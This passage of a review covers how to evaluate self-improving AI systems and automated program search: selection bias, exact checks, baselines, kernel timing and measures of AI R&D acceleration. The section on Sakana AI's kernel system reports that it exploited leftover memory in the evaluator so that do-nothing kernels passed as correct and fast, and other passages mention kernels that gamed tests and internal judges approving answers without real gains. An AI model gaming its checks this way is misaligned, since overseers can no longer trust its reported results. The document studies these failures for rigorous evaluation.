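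The true shares may be lower, because a language model did most of the coding and generally applied the separation rule less strictly than the person who checked it. That person coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In that sample, only 45% of the self-described recursive papers used tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% had at least two such reruns. These percentages are imprecise because they appear to represent only 10 and 3 papers out of 22.

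Chen and colleagues also collected cases in which a loop's own signal improved but progress toward the real goal did not. In a self-play study, a model's internal judge accepted more and more of its answers, but its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

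## Does selection inflate results that can be checked exactly?

The winner's curse requires a score with random error, and some searches use a score that has none. The kissing number, for example, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until an automated search found one with 593. Anyone can check it by calculating the distance between the centres of each of the 175,528 pairs. If no two spheres overlap, the arrangement is valid, however many arrangements the search tried.

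The formula for the best of K equal versions gives an inflation of κ(K) × SE. An exact check makes SE zero, so the inflation is zero however large K is. On a 200-task benchmark, by contrast, the best of 10,000 equally good agents with a true pass rate of 50% would score about 14 points too high.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search

The arrangement of 593 spheres came from AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind that searches for programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) describes its predecessor, FunSearch, which pairs a language model that rewrites one short Python function with an evaluator that runs the function and scores the result. FunSearch keeps the programs that work and includes some of the better ones in the prompt for the next. It was used to search for large cap sets, which are sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2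 in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop that can edit whole files of code. In each round, it draws a parent program and a few others from a database, and a language model proposes edits to the parent. The evaluator then scores the edited program, often running quick tests first to reject bad programs early, and the result goes into the database. The database keeps a varied collection of good programs rather than a single incumbent. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its model, whereas FunSearch used millions.

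For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that themselves search for constructions. Each program starts with the best construction found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it.

### One exact result and one measured result

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications of numbers. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. The new method uses complex numbers. It can be checked with algebra. The 48 products must combine to give the right answer for every pair of matrices, which requires 4,096 coefficients to match. Novikov and colleagues rounded the method's own coefficients to whole or half numbers so that rounding error could not affect the check. The result needs no error bars or second run. Others have since built on it, and the University of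 Lille lists a variant without complex coefficients.

The search that found the 48-multiplication method did involve noise, because the evaluator scored each search program partly by the fraction of random seeds with which it reached its best result. If someone claimed that the winning program finds the method with 30% of seeds, selection could have inflated that figure, and only a test on fresh seeds could confirm it.

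AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule only ranks machines that are already able to run the job, so it can't break anything, but how much it saves depends on the jobs. The search scored rules in a simulator fed with historical workloads, so those workloads were its selection set. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the existing rule. After Google deployed it everywhere, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

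This is the right kind of evidence because neither the recent workloads nor the live measurements were used to choose the rule. But Novikov and colleagues report the 0.7% without an uncertainty interval, and a gain that small is easy to confuse with the effect of a change in the mix of jobs. Running the old and new rules at the same time on randomly chosen groups of machines would prevent that confusion.

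### What an exact check leaves open

An exact check shows that a construction is valid, but not how often the method succeeds or whether the evolutionary search caused the success. A team that tried 1,000 problems and published only its three successes would be reporting valid results from a method that rarely works. Novikov and colleagues do report how many problems they tried. On over 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The problems were hand-picked, and many were suggested by two mathematicians who also advised on how to set them up, so the rates may not hold for other problems.

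Human preparation may explain part of the success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months adjusting their problem descriptions and scoring rules before the system produced valid solutions.

To test whether evolution matters, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of earlier programs. Over three runs, performance fell clearly on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. This is evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's elaborate way of choosing them is necessary.

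### Simple sampling as a baseline

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling generates many programs with a language model and keeps the best, much like random search in architecture search. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, receives three randomly chosen ones that ran without errors, writes another batch, and repeats. Neither method favours high-scoring programs along the way.

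AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. The table covers three of the four domains. AIDE is the greedy agent from the earlier experiments on Kaggle competitions.

| Domain | Budget for each method | Compared with | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
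| Ten Kaggle competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These results support the word "competitive" in the title, but not a claim that simple sampling is better. Two of sequential sampling's six mathematical successes were ties, and two equally good methods would often split ten competitions 6 to 4. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem. When Gideoni and colleagues ran it three times on one of them, packing 26 circles into a square, it found its best packing in only one run.

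The same packing problem shows how much a prompt can matter. With its developers' own prompt, which contains expert hints, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in all three runs. Three runs per prompt are too few to be sure of the difference between prompts, but both simple methods did worse with the hints than without them. If each method uses its own prompt, researchers could therefore credit the search with knowledge that came from a person.

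How people set up the problem mattered even more. On a problem from Fourier analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Simple sampling would apparently have found AlphaEvolve's records on some problems. Sequential sampling equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems, probably with a smaller budget. But on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. The nine problems did not include the 48-multiplication result. A tie at $20 also can't show what would happen at a much larger budget.

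Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs for open mathematical problems, with experiments costing hundreds of dollars each. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its evolutionary system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This suggests that the design of the search may matter, but six out of nine is again weak evidence, and neither rival was simple sampling.

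The winner's curse reappeared in the fourth domain, where the score was noisy. Each method designed roughly 50 to 90 harnesses for answering questions from AIME, the mathematics competition, and chose among them by their accuracy on 30 questions, each asked three times. On the next year's questions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for every automated method, but by only about 5 for a hand-written harness that takes a majority vote. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the score's standard deviation to half a point would take over 60 repetitions per question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good harnesses would look about 5 points better than it is, which is roughly the extra drop for the automated methods.

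All the chosen harnesses did worse than the majority vote. When the most promising harnesses from independent sampling were retested with more repetitions before the choice was made, the one selected roughly equalled the vote.

### Measuring speed

In a search for faster programs, a program's answers can sometimes be checked exactly, but its speed has to be measured. Much of this work concerns kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU. KernelBench has 250 tasks, each with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A kernel's speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's running time.

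The first few runs of a kernel are often slow because the processor is still loading code and data. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, therefore do 25 warm-up runs and then average 2,000 timed ones. Averaging removes the effect of brief fluctuations, but not of conditions that last the whole test, such as a hot processor. If such conditions shift each kernel's average randomly, with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of 40 equally fast kernels will look about 6.5% faster than it is. That hardly matters for a kernel twice as fast as the reference, but it could account for all of a 5% gain.

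*CudaForge* (2025), like many such systems, reports the fastest correct kernel among all its candidates for each task. A developer can remove the luck in that choice by timing the chosen kernel again in a new session, alternating its runs with runs of the reference.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the noise. Lange and colleagues optimised kernels for one input size and then timed them on others. Two simple kernels lost some of their advantage, while a more complex one kept it. When AlphaEvolve's developers optimised a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, they guarded against this by using half of the input sizes for the search and the other half for testing. They report an average speedup of 23% and a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5% of the training time.

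A speedup also depends on the hardware and the reference implementation. One of Lange and colleagues' kernels was 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch on the H100 GPU used for the search, but only 1.3 times as fast on an RTX 4090. Another was 9% slower than ordinary PyTorch but 25 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, which is supposed to be the faster version. Repeating the measurements would not resolve either discrepancy, so anyone claiming a speedup has to name the hardware and the reference.

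### Sakana AI's correction

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes and evolves kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system equalled or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks and over 50× on a few. Counting only the 186 successes raises the median, which was 1.34× over all 250 tasks.

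Within days, an outside user found that some of the kernels had bypassed the correctness check, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how this type of exploit works. The evaluator runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in memory. It then runs a kernel that does nothing and reads the leftover answer as the kernel's result, so the kernel appears both correct and very fast.

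The false speedup came from a fault in the scorer, not a chance error in the timing, so timing the kernel another 2,000 times would have given the same result. Clearing the memory first or reading the code would expose the fault. Selection still made its effect on the results worse. The system's archive had over 17,000 kernels that passed the check, so if only one in 1,000 had passed by exploiting the fault, at least 17 kernels with extreme false speeds would have ranked at the top.

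Other suspicious speedups came from flaws in the tasks. In their later paper, Lange and colleagues ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. After they removed nearly 90 flawed tasks, the average was 1.49. One kernel was 51 times as fast as its reference because the reference multiplied by a diagonal matrix inefficiently. Another was 124 times as fast on a task whose last steps turn a single number into 1 whatever its value, so the kernel could skip the earlier steps. Both kernels gave the right answers, but neither speedup would carry over to well-written code. The second kernel alone would add 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks but barely change the median.

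Reviewers can also keep a flawed task and replace its result. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) inspected the fastest kernel in Sakana's archive for each of 59 tasks. If that kernel had gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, the reviewers moved on to the next fastest until they found a legitimate one.

KernelBench checks correctness only by testing kernels on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a kernel that passed even though it coordinated its parallel calculations incorrectly. When AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32%, Novikov and colleagues also tested each candidate on random inputs during the search, but human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

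## How could a system be shown to have become better at improving itself?

Successive gains alone can't show whether a system has become better at improving itself, because they also depend on the state of the system being improved. Suppose a coding agent edits itself for 20 rounds, and its true pass rate rises from 50% to 60% in the first ten rounds and from 60% to 66% in the next ten. The agent may not have become worse at improving itself, even though the gain fell from 10 points to 6. The later rounds started with a better agent, which probably had fewer easy improvements left. If the second gain had been larger, a bigger budget or one lucky discovery could have explained it.

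### The crossed design

The improver is the part that diagnoses failures and writes changes. To measure its skill separately, developers can save the old improver and the new one, and run each of them from both the original system and the revised one, with the same budget and tasks. The average gains in points might look like this:

| | From the original system (50%) | From the revised system (60%) |
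|---|---|---|
| **Old improver** | 10 | 3 |
| **New improver** | 13 | 6 |

The loop's history records only the old improver's 10-point gain from the earlier start and the new improver's 6-point gain from the later start. Measuring the other two combinations requires new runs. The new improver gains 3 points more than the old one from either start, so it is better even though the logged gain fell.

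If G(I, A) is the average gain in true performance when improver I starts from system A, the quantity to estimate is

improver effect at A = G(new, A) − G(old, A)

Both improvers start from A, so A's performance cancels out and the team only has to compare the final versions on held-out tasks. The effect may differ between starting systems, for example if the new improver works well only on systems like itself.

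An agent that edits itself is both the improver and the system being improved. For this test, the team freezes one copy as the improver and has it edit another. The budget should cover all the computing the improver does, because otherwise an improver that reads twice as many records before each proposal would get extra computing.

### How many runs would it take?

In one of Hu and Tang's settings, with a small model and 16 selection tasks, the standard deviation of gains between runs was about 8 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two improvers would require 16 × 8²/5² ≈ 41 runs of each, according to the formula for comparing two noisy averages. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the same runs raises this to 42. One run of the Self-Improving Coding Agent cost $7,000, so at that price the 84 runs for both improvers would cost almost $600,000.

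The standard deviation of 8 points was estimated from only eight runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 16 points, and the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 20 to 170. With 256 selection tasks, the standard deviation was about 2 points, so four runs of each improver would be enough.

These numbers apply to two particular improvers, but a claim about the loop itself requires testing improvers from several runs of the loop. Suppose improvers from different runs differ in true ability with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the team can do 42 tests in total. Testing one improver 42 times estimates the average ability of the loop's improvers with a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing six improvers seven times each reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

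Pairing the runs may also help, with both improvers in a pair getting the same selection tasks and random seeds, and new ones for each pair. If the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, about 22 pairs are enough. The correlation could be much lower, because two runs diverge as soon as the improvers make different proposals. Pairing should help most when much of the variation comes from lucky or unlucky selection tasks, which the team can check in a pilot study.

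### Ceilings and floors

A score ceiling can hide a real difference between two improvers. If the system starts at 90% and cannot exceed 95%, a good improver and a mediocre one may both bring it to 95%. Comparing them after 10 rounds as well as after 50 would show whether one gets there sooner. Srikanth and colleagues' comparison of two improvers was inconclusive. Both ended near 0.78, about where the main run had ended, so a ceiling is one possible explanation.

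When improvers start from different scores, their ranking can depend on how gains are measured. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of 10 points and removes 20% of the failures, while going from 80% to 86% is a gain of only 6 points but removes 30% of them. If the improvers start from the same score, both measures rank them in the same order.

A floor causes the opposite problem from a ceiling. If the starting system scores zero because of a trivial fault, an improver that fixes the fault will seem far more skilled than one that doesn't.

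### Transferring an improver to a new job

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to have a code-improving program work on its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as earlier work and goes further in testing whether the improver gets better. The system it describes, first released in March 2026, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, hand-written step determines what the agent should improve. A hyperagent is a single program that can edit all of its own code. It contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the changes.

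The metric imp@50 measures improvement ability and is close to G(I, A). A frozen meta agent generates up to 50 new task agents from a given starting point. The agent with the best validation score is selected, and imp@50 is its gain on separate test tasks.

Five runs first evolved hyperagents on two jobs: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues then moved one hyperagent from each run to a new job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They also transferred the two parts separately, which makes this a crossed design. The table gives the median imp@50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% intervals:

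| | Original task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Original meta agent** | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| **Transferred meta agent** | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

With five runs, a bootstrap interval for the median extends from the lowest result to the highest. The intervals in the first column don't overlap, so every run with a transferred meta agent beat every run with the original one. If the meta agent made no difference, this would happen less than 1% of the time. This is clearer evidence than the paper's Wilcoxon signed-rank test, whose exact two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625 with five pairs. Because the job was new, luck on the original selection tasks can't explain the difference either.

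But the test has a severe floor effect. The original task agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, and the transferred task agents also scored about zero at first. Most runs with the original meta agent failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Much of the 0.62 may therefore reflect a corrected answer format and an underlying language model that could already grade fairly well. In another test, a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a published grader that already worked, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. To credit that gain to a better improver, one would have to show that the original meta agent gains less with the same starting grader and budget.

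The transferred meta agents had given themselves useful tools, such as a memory for lessons from earlier versions. One also wrote a tracker that compares the average score of the last five versions with the average of the five before, which is less noisy than comparing single scores.

The advantage largely disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds of self-editing, the hyperagents with transferred improvements reached a median score of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for those starting from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant. Transfer may only speed up early progress, or both groups may have approached a ceiling, since ProofAutoGrader scored 0.67 on the same test.

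Freezing the improver during the original runs did reduce performance. On the robot task, loops with a frozen meta agent reached a median of 0.213 after 100 rounds, while loops that could edit the meta agent reached 0.372. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions that people had adapted to the task reached 0.348, which was not significantly lower than 0.372. In coding, the new system's gains were similar to those of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. An editable improver therefore seems most useful where nobody has written a good one by hand. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

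### Writing good updates and making use of them

A new version of an agent may gain more from self-improvement because it writes better changes or because it uses them better. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated these causes by having one model write harness updates and another do the tasks. They scored the agent on each task before the updater saw the results, so no update was tested on a task whose results had shaped it.

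The first experiment kept the task-solving models fixed and varied the updater among seven models, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 points. Noise could explain much of this difference. If a single SWE-bench score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average over three task-solving models would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the best and worst of seven equally good updaters would typically differ by 2.3 points.

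The small model even had the highest average gain on SkillsBench, at 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the percentages are consistent with a test of 86 tasks, and in that case its lead over Opus would be only about four extra successes in total across three task-solving models. It is safer to conclude that the study found no clear difference between the updaters.

The models that used the updates differed much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best gains were:

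| Task-solving model | Success rate before updates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling. The weakest model had plenty of room to improve but often failed to use the help. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one written skill in only 25% of its attempts, and when it did, it followed the instructions 14% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 96% and 76%. Each gain in the table is the highest of three, one for each updater, so luck could account for about 1.3 points of Claude Opus 4.6's 2.6-point gain.

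These results cast some doubt on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. However, the updaters could edit only skills, prompts and memories, within a fixed procedure. In Evo-Bench, where models tested their own changes and built up a nearly bare harness, the gains varied much more with the updater. The updater's ability probably matters more when the work is more open-ended.

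### Do gains add up over several rounds?

A loop's gains can accumulate even if the improver never gets better. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tests this in two phases with three optimisers, including RELAI-VCL, a product of the company that ran the study. Each optimiser used 200 task attempts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. It then used another 200 on those 12 tasks and 10 new ones. The final scores are based on two attempts per task.

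The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of successes. The middle column comes from subtracting each agent's first-phase successes from its total on all 22 tasks:

| Agent | 12 original tasks, after phase 1 (of 24) | Ten new tasks, before phase 2 (of 20) | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
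| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

The study concludes that only RELAI-VCL both transferred well and kept improving. Across all 22 tasks, its successes rose from 32 before the second phase to 34 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Meta Harness did slightly better on the new tasks. GEPA's poor transfer is more believable because its prompt contained lessons about individual tasks and grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase, but its successes on new tasks fell by only three.

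No fresh tasks remained after the second phase, so the final scores don't show whether the later gains generalise. To test whether the first phase helped the second, researchers could give the unchanged agent the second phase's budget on the same 22 tasks, then score both resulting agents on unused tasks. This would test only whether a better starting agent helps, because the optimisers stayed the same.

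### Testing research ability directly

Some evidence concerns the abilities that a self-improving system would need. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe Scale AI's test of whether agents can do AI research, with 45 tasks such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. The agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100 GPU, and its submission then faces a hidden test. The score is the share of the gap closed between the baseline and the best possible result:

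score = (submission − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

Raising accuracy from 11% to 74% closes 71% of the gap to 100%. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived.

The hidden tests protect these scores from the winner's curse, but 29.7% is hard to interpret because the ideal result used for scoring isn't always achievable. If a task's ideal is zero loss on ordinary text, for instance, even an excellent researcher would get a low score, because no language model can predict every word. Results from human experts with the same budget would be a better reference point.

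The benchmark can compare old and new improvers fairly because every model starts from the same baselines. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, and GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, scored 24.9%. If the difference between their scores varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference has a standard error of 3 points, so the improvement is likely but uncertain. Even a certain improvement wouldn't prove that a closed loop exists, because it wouldn't show how much GPT-6 Astra contributed to building its successor.

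### Measuring acceleration inside a company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a real case of AI helping to build later AI. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. If the contributions add, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

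The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

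In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the benchmarks consist of tasks with answers a computer can check, and that companies train models on the same kind of task. Scores could therefore accelerate more than research ability in general. The acceleration can still be real, since much of AI research consists of writing code and running measurable experiments, but it is weaker evidence that systems are getting better at choosing good research questions.

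The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety policy. One of the policy's thresholds is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. But METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, and its interval extends well above and below it.

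The assessment is better evidence of a working feedback loop than a benchmark score, because it concerns the development of actual models. It doesn't conflict with the low scores on RSI Bench, since the benchmark's agents work alone, while people at Anthropic still help choose and direct the research. But it covers only one company, and nobody can rerun that year with the older models. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration therefore depends on judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

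A company could test this more directly by randomly assigning research projects to teams using either its newest model or an older one, with equal computing budgets and similar starting points. Each project would count as one run, so a reliable answer might take dozens of projects.
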